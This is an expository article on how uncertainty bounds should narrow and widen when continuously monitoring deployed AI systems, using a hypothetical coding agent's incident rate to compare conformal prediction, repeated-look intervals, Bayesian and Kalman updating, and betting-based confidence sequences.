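# How uncertainty bounds should narrow and widen in the continuous monitoring of AI systems

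## What an uncertainty bound in AI monitoring promises

An uncertainty bound is a range around an estimate or forecast, with a percentage that describes how often the range should contain the true value. Operators of deployed AI systems need such bounds because they usually have to estimate or forecast the quantities they care about. For example, they check a sample of sessions to estimate what share of all sessions had an incident, or they forecast a risk score and find out an hour later how far off they were. A display might read "1.2% of sessions, 90% bound 0.8% to 1.7%". The 90% can mean several things, and the meaning the operator intends determines whether the range may narrow as data accumulate and when it has to widen again.

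Runtime monitors and deployment risk dashboards both produce these bounds. A runtime monitor is software that watches a system while it works and raises an alarm when some signal crosses a limit. A deployment risk dashboard shows a current estimate of risk and updates it as observations arrive. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, makes a similar distinction, saying that recent monitors detect whether risk has passed a threshold but do not maintain an updated probabilistic estimate of where the risk comes from. An alarm needs only a lower bound, because it only has to detect whether the risk already exceeds the limit. A dashboard also needs an upper bound, because its readers want to know when the risk has fallen as well.

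*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple runtime monitor for a large language model (LLM). A second model, called the verifier, reads the output as it appears and estimates at each step the probability that the output is safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the team ran the verifier on labeled past outputs and took the highest threshold that kept the rate of false alarms on safe outputs within a chosen limit, after a small correction for sample size. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the correction allows four false alarms, since (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 5%.

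This guarantee comes in two strengths. The weaker version keeps the false-alarm rate under the limit on average, over all the sets of past outputs that one might have drawn. The stronger version keeps it there for all but a small, chosen fraction of those sets, but requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both versions stayed within their limits on step-by-step mathematics solutions and flagged wrong answers about halfway through, earlier than the rival monitors that caught more of them. How much the monitor caught depended on the verifier. One trained for the task found nearly all the harmful outputs in its dataset, while Llama Guard, a general safety filter, found fewer than 80% in conversations where testers had tried to provoke the model. False alarms stayed within the limit in both cases, so a monitor can meet its guarantee and still miss many harmful outputs. The guarantee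 also assumes that past and new outputs are exchangeable, which may not hold in much of continuous monitoring.

### Two monitors for one coding agent

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and executes code on its own. Each day auditors pick 100 of its sessions at random and record whether each one had an incident. For the first 100 days the true incident rate is 1%. On day 101 it rises to 4% and stays there. Nobody at the company knows either figure. The auditors estimate the rate from the incidents they find, about one a day before the rise and about four a day after it.

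A second monitor, working on a different stream, forecasts the agent's average risk score for the next hour on a scale from 0 to 1. It receives the actual average when the hour ends.

A single day of auditing provides little evidence about the incident rate. At a rate of 1%, about 37% of days have no incidents and 2% have four or more. At a rate of 4%, about 43% of days still have three or fewer, so a day with three incidents could come from either period.

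### A rate and the next observation

A confidence interval is a range for an unknown but fixed quantity, such as the incident rate during the first 100 days, and its width can shrink towards zero as the sample grows. By day 100 the auditors have checked 10,000 sessions, and the textbook approximation gives a 90% interval that extends about 0.16 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many sessions.

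The textbook formula is only approximate, and it is least accurate when incidents are few. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses an interval that is valid at any sample size for independent outcomes between a and b: the sample average plus or minus (b − a)√(ln(2/α)/(2n)). Here n is the number of observations and α (alpha) is the target miss rate, the share of misses that the method allows. For the same 10,000 sessions and α = 10%, this comes to 1.2 percentage points on either side, which is more than the incident rate itself. The interval is this wide because the formula doesn't take into account how rare incidents are. Like the textbook interval, it narrows toward zero width as n grows.

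A prediction interval is a range for the next observation, and it does not keep narrowing as data accumulate. Even if the auditors knew that the incident rate was exactly 1%, the number of incidents in 100 sessions would still vary from day to day. The range from zero to one incident would cover only 74% of days, and the range from zero to two would cover 92%. A 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's count therefore has to run from zero to two, however many years of records the auditors have. For the hourly risk score, more data can improve both the forecast and the estimate of its typical error. The interval then shrinks to the natural spread of scores around the best available forecast, and narrowing it further would reduce its coverage.

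When the incident rate can change, a bound can also target the running risk, which is the average incident rate from the start of monitoring to the present. On day 110 the running risk is about 1.3%, while the current rate is 4%. A narrow and correct bound on the running risk can therefore exclude the current rate, which is the number the operator most needs.

### What 90% coverage can mean

Coverage is the probability that a bound contains its target, or the share of occasions on which it does. A miss is an occasion on which it does not. With α, the target miss rate, set at 20%, ten hourly forecasts should produce about two misses, and both of the following records have exactly two.

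| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit |
| Record B | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss | miss |

Average coverage is 80% in both records, but by the end of hour 10 the bound in record B has just missed twice in a row. If misses are independent, a bound with 80% coverage will miss the last two times in a record by chance one time in 25, so these misses suggest a problem but don't prove one. The records differ in local coverage, which counts only a recent window and is 80% for A and 60% for B over the last five hours. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, used a window of 500 trading days centred on each day to judge their forecasts of stock-market volatility. A live monitor has data for only the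 past half of such a window.

Record A may be no better. Suppose the agent had write access to production servers only in hours 3 and 8. Coverage is then zero in the high-stakes hours and perfect in the rest, and measuring it over a window of any length would not reveal this.

So the percentage alone doesn't specify the guarantee. The most common guarantee is coverage at one time, or marginal coverage, which means that the next observation falls inside the interval with probability at least 1 − α. This probability averages over everything random, including the past data used to build the interval. Coverage given the history is stronger. It requires a probability of at least 1 − α for the next hour given what the monitor has already recorded, whether that was a quiet night or a spike ten minutes ago.

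Long-run coverage means that the share of misses approaches α as the hours accumulate. It doesn't guarantee coverage in any particular hour. Gibbs and Candès proved that adaptive conformal inference, which widens intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after each success, has this property without any assumption about how the data arise. The property is weak, because a monitor that repeatedly issued an unlimited interval for nine hours and an empty one for the tenth would have long-run coverage of exactly 90% but would be worthless.

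Subgroup coverage has to hold for each group separately, and overall coverage doesn't guarantee this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives an extreme example in which 90% of people belong to group A and the rest to group B. If the intervals always cover people in group A and never cover anyone in group B, overall coverage is still 90%.

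A milder case appeared in a system much like the hourly risk monitor. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) collected signals about 50 AI agents every hour and forecast a quality score for each. Day-ahead coverage averaged 80.4% across the agents, against a target of 80%, but they report 64.6% for the 15 agents on which online platforms disagreed most. Calibrating that group separately raised its coverage to 80.4% and made its intervals 22% wider. The paper gives inconsistent counts of volatile agents with coverage below 75% (five in one passage, eleven in another), so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

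A confidence sequence is a series of ranges, one for each moment, constructed so that the probability that all of them contain their targets is 1 − α. An operator who checks the incident rate each morning and acts on the first alarming figure needs this guarantee, because an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance.

### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

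Observations are exchangeable when every reordering of them has the same joint probability distribution, so their order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement, such as the 100 sessions that auditors pick at random from a single day's traffic. Audits that run from day 50 to day 150 are not exchangeable, because the later ones find more incidents.

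Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn exchangeability into a prediction interval. The most widely used member, split conformal prediction, divides the past data in two. For the hourly risk score it works like this:

1. Fit the forecaster on one part of the data and then leave it unchanged.
2. For each hour in the other part, the calibration set, compute a nonconformity score, a number that measures how badly the observation fits the forecast. The absolute error will do.
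3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounding up.
4. Forecast the next hour, then add and subtract that score.

The calibration hours have to be separate from the data used to build the forecaster, because its errors on that data tend to be smaller than its errors on new data.

With 19 calibration scores and α = 10%, (19 + 1) × 0.9 is 18, so the method uses the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.06 and the forecast for the next hour is 0.30, the interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36.

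The 90% follows from the rank of the next hour's nonconformity score. When the hour is over, its score joins the 19 calibration scores to make twenty. If the twenty are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The interval contains the actual value exactly when the new score is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration score, which means it takes one of the lowest 18 ranks. The probability of that is 18/20, or 90%. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the forecaster. A poor forecaster makes large errors and gets a wide interval, but the coverage is the same.

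Because the new observation is counted along with the old ones, an operator who wants 99% coverage and uses the largest of the 19 errors as the bound gets only 19/20, or 95%. For 99%, the rule in step 3 requires a 20th score, but there are only 19, so the only interval with that guarantee is an unlimited one. A finite interval at that level takes at least 99 calibration scores.

As calibration data grow, the interval's width settles near a fixed value instead of shrinking to zero. With 1,999 scores, the method takes the 1,800th smallest, which lies close to the level that 90% of all errors stay under. The extra data make coverage steadier. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a monitor's particular set will give somewhat more or less. For independent observations without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution,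 which in this example has mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). The standard deviation is then 6.5 percentage points with 19 scores and 0.7 with 1,999. With 19 scores, there is about an 8% chance that the interval's real coverage is below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%.

All of these figures require exchangeability, and the Beta distribution requires full independence. Hourly risk scores may not meet either condition, because bad hours often follow one another and traffic at night differs from traffic at noon. The same problem arises within a single session. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's steps depend on earlier ones, so applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the session as a whole.

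### Regime shifts, bursts and feedback

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that generates the stream of observations a monitor receives. The jump from 1% to 4% on day 101 is an example. New software versions are a common cause. Gao and colleagues treat agent releases as breaks in exchangeability, and their fixed-width intervals lost coverage around a release of the coding tool Windsurf. A burst is a temporary cluster of anomalies, after which the stream returns to its earlier behaviour. An outage that makes the coding agent retry failed commands for three hours would produce a burst. In the first hour or two, a burst and a regime shift can look identical in the data.

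Either one breaks the rank argument. Suppose an update to the agent makes every hourly forecast wrong by more than 0.06. Every new score then falls in the top two of the twenty ranks, instead of being equally likely to take any of them. Coverage drops to zero, but the dashboard still shows 90%, because no step of split conformal prediction checks whether earlier intervals missed.

Methods that do look back rely on feedback, the information that arrives after a bound is issued and shows whether it missed. The simplest feedback is one digit per forecast, 1 for a miss and 0 for a success. The monitor of hourly risk scores gets that digit an hour later and can use it to correct itself. The auditors monitoring the incident rate see more sessions and more incidents, but they never learn the true rate. They cannot count how often their interval has missed it, so the interval has to be valid because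 of how it is constructed.

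## Rules of thumb that narrow bounds as data accumulate

Operators often narrow a bound by a simple rule instead of a method with a proven guarantee. Four such rules are common, and they give different results on the coding agent's audits. By day 110 the auditors have checked 11,000 sessions. If the counts match their averages, they have found 140 incidents, 100 in the first 100 days and 40 in the ten days since the rate rose to 4%. The table shows the bound that each rule would give at the end of day 110 for a dashboard that labeled it 95%.

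| Rule | Formula for the bound | Bound on day 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor | p ± 2 points × 0.99^t | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Ordinary interval on all data | p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) | 1.06% to 1.48% |
| Bayesian updating with a constant rate | middle 95% of Beta(a + x, b + n − x) | 1.08% to 1.50% |
| Ten-day window | p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), last ten days only | 2.8% to 5.2% |

Here t is the number of days, n the number of sessions, x the number of incidents and p the share x/n. The parameters a and b, both 1 in this table, describe the operator's starting assumption. Only the ten-day window produces bounds that contain the current rate of 4%. The other three rules produce bounds around the running risk of 1.3%.

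### Cutting the width by a fixed factor

The simplest rule narrows the bound by a fixed percentage every day. Suppose the operator starts with 2 points on either side of the estimate, which is about right for one day's 100 sessions at a rate of 1%, and cuts this by 1% a day. After a year, the bound would be 0.05 points on either side (2 × 0.99^365). The auditors would have checked 36,500 sessions by then, and even if the rate had stayed at 1% throughout, that sample would justify narrowing the bound no further than 0.10 points. The operator's bound would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time after one year, and less than 3% of the time after two.

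The rule fails because sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, not by a fixed percentage each day. With 100 sessions a day, the width should be multiplied by √(t/(t + 1)) from day t to day t + 1. That factor is 0.71 on the second day, 0.99 around day 50 and 0.9986 after a year, so a cut of 1% a day is right only around day 50. The bound is wider than it needs to be until about day 280 and too narrow after that.

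Narrowing the bound by a fixed 1% a day would suit an audit programme whose total number of checked sessions grew by about 2% a day, because sampling error would also fall by 1% a day. But a year of such growth would multiply the total about 1,500 times. Even then, the data would affect only the middle of the bound, and its width would shrink by 1% even on a day when the auditors checked nothing.

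### Recomputing a 95% interval at every refresh

The ordinary interval narrows at the right pace when the rate is constant. It works best when the operator fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the data only once, a condition that a dashboard no longer meets at its second refresh.

A significance test at the 5% level, applied to the true rate, gives a false positive whenever the 95% interval misses, so results about repeated tests carry over to repeated intervals. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in 1969, and Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints some of their figures. A longer series comes from Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, for normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks:

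| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one interval has missed | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

An operator who checks the dashboard daily for the first 100 days therefore has roughly a 37% chance of seeing at least one wrong interval, even though the agent has not changed. The exact figure depends on the kind of data. For a test repeated after every either-or outcome, Ludbrook gives 5.5% after ten looks and 23% after 100, because the first few outcomes can hardly ever reach significance. The textbook interval for a rare incident, by contrast, is wrong too often early on, because p and the interval's width are both zero until the auditors find their first incident. If the true rate is 1%, the bound on the first evening would miss it 37% of the time.

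The chance that the interval has missed the true value at least once climbs to 100% because new data can always push the estimate far enough away. The interval misses whenever the ratio of the estimate's error to its standard error, the typical size of such errors at that sample size, goes beyond 1.96 in either direction. Today's ratio is almost the same as yesterday's because the two samples largely overlap, but the correlation between an earlier ratio and a later one fades as data accumulate, to 0.5 when the sample has grown fourfold and 0.1 when it has grown a hundredfold. In Pocock's figures, about 22% of the records with no miss in the first 10 looks have one by the 100th, and about 25% of those with none in the first 100 have one by the 1,000th.

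The largest excursions of the ratio grow roughly like √(2 ln ln n), by the law of the iterated logarithm, so they eventually exceed 1.96 or any other fixed number. They grow so slowly that nearly half of all records are still clean after 1,000 looks, which an operator could easily mistake for proof that the method works.

Companies met the same problem with live dashboards for A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reproduce a dashboard from a commercial platform on which a test crossed the 95% threshold although both versions were identical. They report that continuous checking can more than double the error rate within 10,000 samples, and that anyone who waits for the first significant result will eventually get one. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise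 A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes 10,000 simulated tests in which both versions had a 10% success rate. The false-positive rate rose towards 100% when an ordinary test was applied repeatedly, but stayed below 5% with two methods designed for continuous monitoring.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports the same result for simulated surveys in which people choose between two profiles. The simulated choices were random, so no attribute had any effect. Recomputing the ordinary test after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, severely inflated the false positive rate, while the continuous-monitoring version again kept it below 5%.

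If the operator can fix the number of looks in advance, a stricter significance level at each look corrects for the repetition. For ten looks, Pocock gives a level of 1.06% instead of 5%. An interval then extends 2.56 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, which makes it about 30% wider. His example is a lymphoma trial with five planned analyses, where a p-value had to fall below 1.58% to count as significant. The p-value at the last analysis was below 5% but not below 1.58%, and Pocock judged the apparent advantage of one treatment "interesting but inconclusive". *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits a two-page note by McPherson with explaining this correction to clinicians. McPherson also insisted that the trial protocol state the number and timing of the looks.

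Dashboard monitoring has no last look, so no such correction is available. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) proves that no constant significance requirement can work for a test of unlimited length. The multiplier has to grow slowly with the sample size, as it does in a confidence sequence, instead of staying at 1.96 or 2.56.

### Assuming that the rate is constant

Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the operator assumes about the incident rate before the audits begin. The usual prior for a rate is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which act like a incidents and b incident-free sessions already seen. After x incidents in n sessions, the updated distribution, or posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + n − x).

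This rule works best when data are few and the operator has relevant experience. Suppose experience with an earlier version of the agent justifies a = 2 and b = 198, a prior centred on 1%. If the first day's audit finds nothing, the 95% bound runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%, whereas the ordinary interval would have zero width.

Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian updating also solves the problem of repeated looks. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) argues that a Bayesian result keeps its interpretation no matter how often one looks at the data. But *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* reports simulations in which a Bayesian test with an uninformative prior did not control false positives.

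The two positions are compatible because they concern different guarantees. If a company monitors thousands of agents whose incident rates follow the prior, 95% of its final Bayesian bounds will contain the true rate, even if it stops each audit whenever it likes. But for a single agent with a fixed rate, the bound will miss the true rate at some point if someone keeps checking for long enough. The first guarantee is useful to a company with many similar agents and a well-founded prior. An operator who acts on the first alarming figure from one agent needs a guarantee that covers every check at once, which Bayesian updating doesn't provide.

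If they pool all the data, the Bayesian rule and the ordinary interval both fail to account for a change in the rate. On day 110 the posterior mean is 1.28%, about 25 posterior standard deviations below the current rate of 4%. The model assumes a constant rate, so it treats the increase over the last ten days as chance variation and gives each session from those days the same weight as each session from the first hundred.

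Collecting more data corrects this very slowly. The pooled estimate reaches 2% after 50 days at the new rate and 3.5% after 500. Its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the record, but the interval narrows too. If the counts matched their averages, the ordinary interval would take about 17 years to include 4%. Until then, it would be a reasonable bound only on the running risk.

### Using only recent data

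A rolling window applies the ordinary formula to the last few days and drops everything older. On day 110, a ten-day window holds 40 incidents in 1,000 sessions, or 4% plus or minus 1.2 points. This estimate fully reflects the change because every session in the window came after it. Five days earlier, half of the sessions in the window were from before the change, and the estimate would have been about 2.5%.

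But the window's interval stops narrowing once the window is full. While the rate stays at 1%, a ten-day window gives about 0.6 points on either side on both day 10 and day 1,000, whereas the pooled interval is down to 0.2 points by day 100. The rule works best when the rate hardly moves within the window but may move a good deal over several windows. It also treats sessions as independent, so its bound is too narrow when incidents arrive in clusters.

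Exponential forgetting gradually reduces the weight of old days instead of dropping them at a cutoff. Each evening, the new estimate is λ times the old estimate plus (1 − λ) times the day's share of sessions with an incident, where λ (lambda) is a number slightly below 1. Each day's weight is thus multiplied by λ with every day that passes. When the incident rate is constant, the estimate varies as much as one from a window of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) days, so λ = 0.82 corresponds to about ten days. After the jump to 4%, the estimate is 2.9% on day 105, closer to the new rate than the window's estimate, but only 3.6% on day 110 because the old data still has some weight.

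Neither variant solves the problem of repeated looks, and a short memory makes it worse. Ten-day windows that don't overlap share no data, so each gives the bounds another chance to miss the true value. A year contains 36 such windows, and even if each had exactly 95% coverage, the chance of at least one miss would be 84%.

### Kalman filters with too little process noise

A Kalman filter is a procedure for tracking a hidden quantity that may change between measurements. It stores an estimate and a variance P, which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. In the simplest version, for the agent's incident rate, the filter does three things each day:

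1. It adds the process noise q to P. This is the variance of the change that the model expects in the true rate from one day to the next.
2. It computes the gain K = P/(P + r), where r is the variance of a single day's measurement.
3. It moves the estimate by K times the difference between the day's measured share and the old estimate, then multiplies P by 1 − K.

With q = 0 and no prior information, the gain on day t is 1/t and the estimate is the average of all the daily measurements so far. The constant-rate model is therefore a Kalman filter without process noise. On day 100, the new measurement moves the estimate by only a hundredth of the difference between them, and P keeps falling whether or not the estimate is accurate.

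Engineers call the outcome filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) traces it to repeatedly underestimating the error. Each measurement reduces the variance, and if the model doesn't add enough back between measurements, new observations have almost no influence. The estimate can then drift far from the truth and never return. The paper lists neglected model errors as one cause. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) also links divergence to filters that underestimate their own error.

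A Kalman filter has to approximate the relation between the hidden state and the measurements when that relation is nonlinear. According to *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024), the filter's stated uncertainty can then fall much faster than its actual error as the measurements become more precise. The filter gives new measurements too little weight to correct its mistakes, and in some cases the actual error rises.

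The table shows the effect of process noise in the running example. It assumes that one day's measurement has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, which is correct for 100 sessions at a rate of 1%.

| Expected daily change in the rate (standard deviation) | 95% bound on day 100 | Estimate on day 110 | Time after the rise until the bound contains 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.2 points | 1.3% | decades |
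| 0.1 points | ±0.6 points | 2.9% | about 16 days |
| 0.3 points | ±1.0 points | 3.8% | 4 days |

The situation is somewhat worse than these averages suggest, because a day's measurement varies about twice as much at a rate of 4% as at 1%, and a filter with a fixed r does not account for the difference.

Two standard methods, both called covariance inflation, keep the variance from collapsing. *An Optimal Experimental Design Framework for Adaptive Inflation and Covariance Localization* (2018) distinguishes additive inflation, which adds a fixed amount to the variance, from multiplicative inflation, which scales it by a factor. *Ensemble-filtered vortex modeling of strongly disturbed aerodynamic flows* (2020) recommends additive inflation for model errors, where it supplies process noise the model lacks. Multiplicative inflation suits sampling errors, which arise when a filter estimates its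 variance from a small set of simulations. For two filters that track air flow, multiplying the standard deviation by 1.01 and 1.03 at each step typically gave the best results.

Such small inflation factors have a large effect over time. In the one-number filter for the incident rate, a factor of 1.01 would stop the gain from falling below about 2%, and a factor of 1.03 would hold it at about 6%. Without inflation, the gain reaches 2% on day 50 and keeps falling towards zero.

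A discount factor is another way to write multiplicative inflation. The filter divides P by a number δ (delta) slightly below 1 instead of adding q. The gain then settles at 1 − δ, and the filter becomes exponential forgetting with λ = δ. Discounting also fixes the Bayesian rule. If the operator multiplies both Beta parameters by 0.9 each evening before adding the day's counts, the posterior never carries more weight than about 1,000 sessions would give it. On day 110, its 95% bound is about 2.0% to 4.1%, which just includes the current rate.

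The operator still has to choose the inflation factor. According to the paper on nonlinear Kalman filters, the results depend heavily on this factor, which typically needs extensive tuning. A factor tuned on a quiet period will be too small for a sudden change, and one tuned on a turbulent period will keep the bounds wide for months when nothing happens.

A less obvious weakness is that, in a linear filter with fixed settings, the measured values affect the estimate but not its variance, P. The bound is therefore as wide after ten bad forecasts in a row as after ten good ones. Process noise and discounting stop the bound from becoming absurdly narrow, but they don't make it widen in response to misses.

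### Where a model is the better choice

Despite these weaknesses, a model is usually a better choice than the other rules when data are scarce but much is known about the system. For example, a company that has released twenty versions of an agent can estimate how much the incident rate tends to differ between versions and use that estimate as a prior. The first week of data on a new version then gives a usable bound instead of a very wide one.

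Another case is a gap in the data, such as when auditors stop work for 30 days. A filter set for a daily change of 0.1 points would widen its bound from 0.6 to 1.2 points on either side, because it adds process noise for every day without a measurement. The pooled interval would stay the same. Models also help when several noisy signals, such as user complaints and automated flags, reflect one hidden level of risk, or when the operator wants to forecast what an intervention would do.

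These advantages depend on a model that describes the stream reasonably well, and the operator needs enough past data to check that it does. With a long record of forecasts and outcomes, an operator can estimate q and r and see whether the errors are as large as the filter predicts. For a newly deployed agent with no such record, the operator mostly has to guess q, which makes the width of the bound mostly a guess too.

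*CENTRY*, a recent Bayesian proposal, represents the risks from an AI system's datasets, hardware and models as three slowly changing hidden states, and updates a probability distribution for each after every interaction. It includes a proof that in the simplest version, with one number per state and some process noise, the variance settles at a positive value, so the bounds don't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

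Its worked example shows how much of a bound's width can come from the model. A medical assistant gives an unusually confident answer, and the monitor estimates the dataset-risk state at 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. The monitor then restricts the sources that the assistant may use. The forecast for the next step is −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.195, and the probability of elevated risk drops from 98% to 2%. Both the fall and the narrowing come from an assumed equation of the restriction's effect, because no new interaction has occurred yet. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations, but a real dashboard built this way could show risk falling before there was any evidence that it had.

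As the paper acknowledges, its guarantees are conditional in the same way. The guarantee that risk will stay within budget over a chosen period requires well-calibrated estimates of the chance of exceeding that budget, and interventions that can keep those estimates low enough. Another theorem limits the expected delay in detecting a lasting rise in risk, but it assumes that the filter has the correct new drift value from the moment of the change. In practice, a monitor would have to infer the change and its size from the data. No one has yet tested the framework experimentally on large AI systems, so there is no evidence on how often its assumptions hold.

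## Bounding an incident rate that is checked continuously

Because the coding agent's auditors check their estimate every morning, they need a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, write its guarantee in terms of the sample size t:

P(for every t, the interval at t contains its target) ≥ 1 − α

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) notes that this bound differs from an ordinary confidence interval mainly because "for every t" is inside the probability. Howard and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to coverage at whatever moment the operator stops, even if the operator stops because the latest figure looked alarming. Other authors call this kind of bound an always-valid or anytime confidence interval.

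### A bet against each candidate rate

The construction starts with one candidate incident rate, say 1%. A hypothetical bettor with one dollar suspects that the true rate is 4% and bets on every audited session. The bettor's money is multiplied by 0.04/0.01, or 4, after a session with an incident and by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, after a session without one. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome at a 4% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate.

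If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at one dollar however long the game lasts. Typical wealth shrinks, to about 19 cents after a day with one incident in 100 sessions, but rare lucky runs keep the average at one dollar. If the true rate is 4%, wealth typically grows by about 2.6% per session and passes 20 dollars after about 116 sessions, just over one day of audits.

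Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, write the multiplier in a general form, 1 + λ(X − m), where m is the candidate rate and X is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise. λ (lambda) is the size and direction of the bet, about 3.03 in the example. The bettor may change λ before each session based on all earlier results, as long as the wealth can never become negative. When m is the true rate, X − m averages zero, so no strategy can raise the expected wealth. X can also be any score between 0 and 1, such as the severity of an incident.

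By Ville's inequality, if the bettor's wealth starts at 1, never goes below zero and cannot grow in expectation, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Suppose α = 5% and the bettor starts with one dollar and quits on first reaching 20 dollars. Quitting can't raise the expected wealth above one dollar, but if the chance of reaching 20 dollars were more than 5%, the expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1 dollar. Ville's inequality covers all moments together, whereas Markov's inequality gives the same limit only for a single moment chosen in advance.

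The confidence sequence comes from playing this game against every possible rate at once:

1. For each candidate rate m between 0% and 100%, start a separate game with one dollar.
2. After each audited session, update the wealth in every game.
3. Report as the current bound all the candidates whose games hold less than 1/α dollars.

The true rate is one of the candidates, and the bound misses it only if the wealth in the game for that rate reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, so the operator doesn't have to correct for the number of candidates or looks.

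The bettor still has to decide which rate to bet on. One solution is to divide the dollar among many bettors who each favour a different rate. Their combined wealth is still fair, because an average of fair games is fair. If they spread the money evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, which gives the uniform mixture, the wealth against a candidate m after x incidents in n sessions is

1 / [(n + 1) × P(x incidents in n sessions at rate m)]

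A candidate rate therefore stays in the bound as long as the observed count has a probability of more than α/(n + 1) at that rate. Equivalently, the bound consists of all rates at which the Bayesian posterior density is more than α times the prior density. An operator who already runs Bayesian updating with a constant rate can thus use the same Beta distribution to get a guarantee that holds at every look, though the range will be wider.

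Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prefer a strategy that splits the dollar in two, bets one part on a rate above m and the other on a rate below m, and sizes the bets using the variance observed so far. The wealth in such a game is an example of an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. Some hypotheses allow so many distributions that no single betting game can provide evidence against all of them, but a useful e-process may still exist.

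### Zero incidents in 10,000 sessions

Suppose the first 100 days of audits had found no incidents. If the data were checked only once, at the end, the 95% upper bound would be the incident rate m at which 10,000 sessions would have a 5% chance of producing no incidents. Solving (1 − m)^10,000 = 0.05 gives about 3.0/10,000, or 0.03%.

With the uniform mixture, a candidate drops out when (1 − m)^n falls to 0.05/(n + 1). The upper bound is then approximately

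ln((n + 1)/0.05)/n = 12.2/10,000 = 0.12%

This bound is four times as high, and the uniform mixture would need about 46,000 clean sessions to bring it down to 0.03%. The numerator is larger by ln(10,001), or about 9.2, because the bets are spread uniformly and the bound has to hold no matter when it is checked.

How much continuous checking widens the bound depends on the bets. A bettor who put the whole dollar on a rate of zero would have 20 dollars in the game against 0.03% after 10,000 clean sessions, so the bound would match the one for a single look. But the first incident would wipe out this bettor's money in every game, and the bound could never again exclude any rate. A bettor who uses the uniform mixture still has money after an incident, but starts with very little on rates near zero, which are the rates a clean record supports.

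An operator who expects incidents to be rare can choose something in between. If the bettors spread their money according to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1,000, which has a mean of about 0.1%, the bound after 10,000 clean sessions is ln(11 × 20)/10,000, or 0.054%. The coverage guarantee holds for any spread chosen before the audits begin, whereas a Bayesian bound with a badly chosen prior has no such guarantee. If the agent has many more incidents than expected, the bound is wider than it needed to be but keeps its coverage.

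Howard and colleagues find the same trade-off in all confidence sequences, since tightening a bound at some sample sizes loosens it at others. Tuning for the wrong sample size usually widens the bound only modestly. One of their standard 95% bounds extends about 3.0 standard errors on either side at the sample size it is tuned for and 3.6 at a sample size a hundred times larger, compared with 1.96 for the textbook interval. With a different choice of bets, they keep the width below twice that of the textbook interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

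### Using the variance

The Hoeffding interval, given by the earlier formula for outcomes between a and b, is just as wide when incidents are rare as when they are common. After 100 incidents in 10,000 sessions, the 95% Hoeffding interval extends 1.36 percentage points on either side of the observed rate, while the textbook interval, which uses the variance, extends 0.2 points.

Hoeffding's formula allows for the largest variance that outcomes between 0 and 1 can have, which is 0.25. An incident rate has that variance only at 50%. At a rate of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, so the standard deviation is five times smaller. This accounts for most of the sevenfold gap in width. The remaining factor of about 1.4 arises because Hoeffding's guarantee doesn't rely on an approximation.

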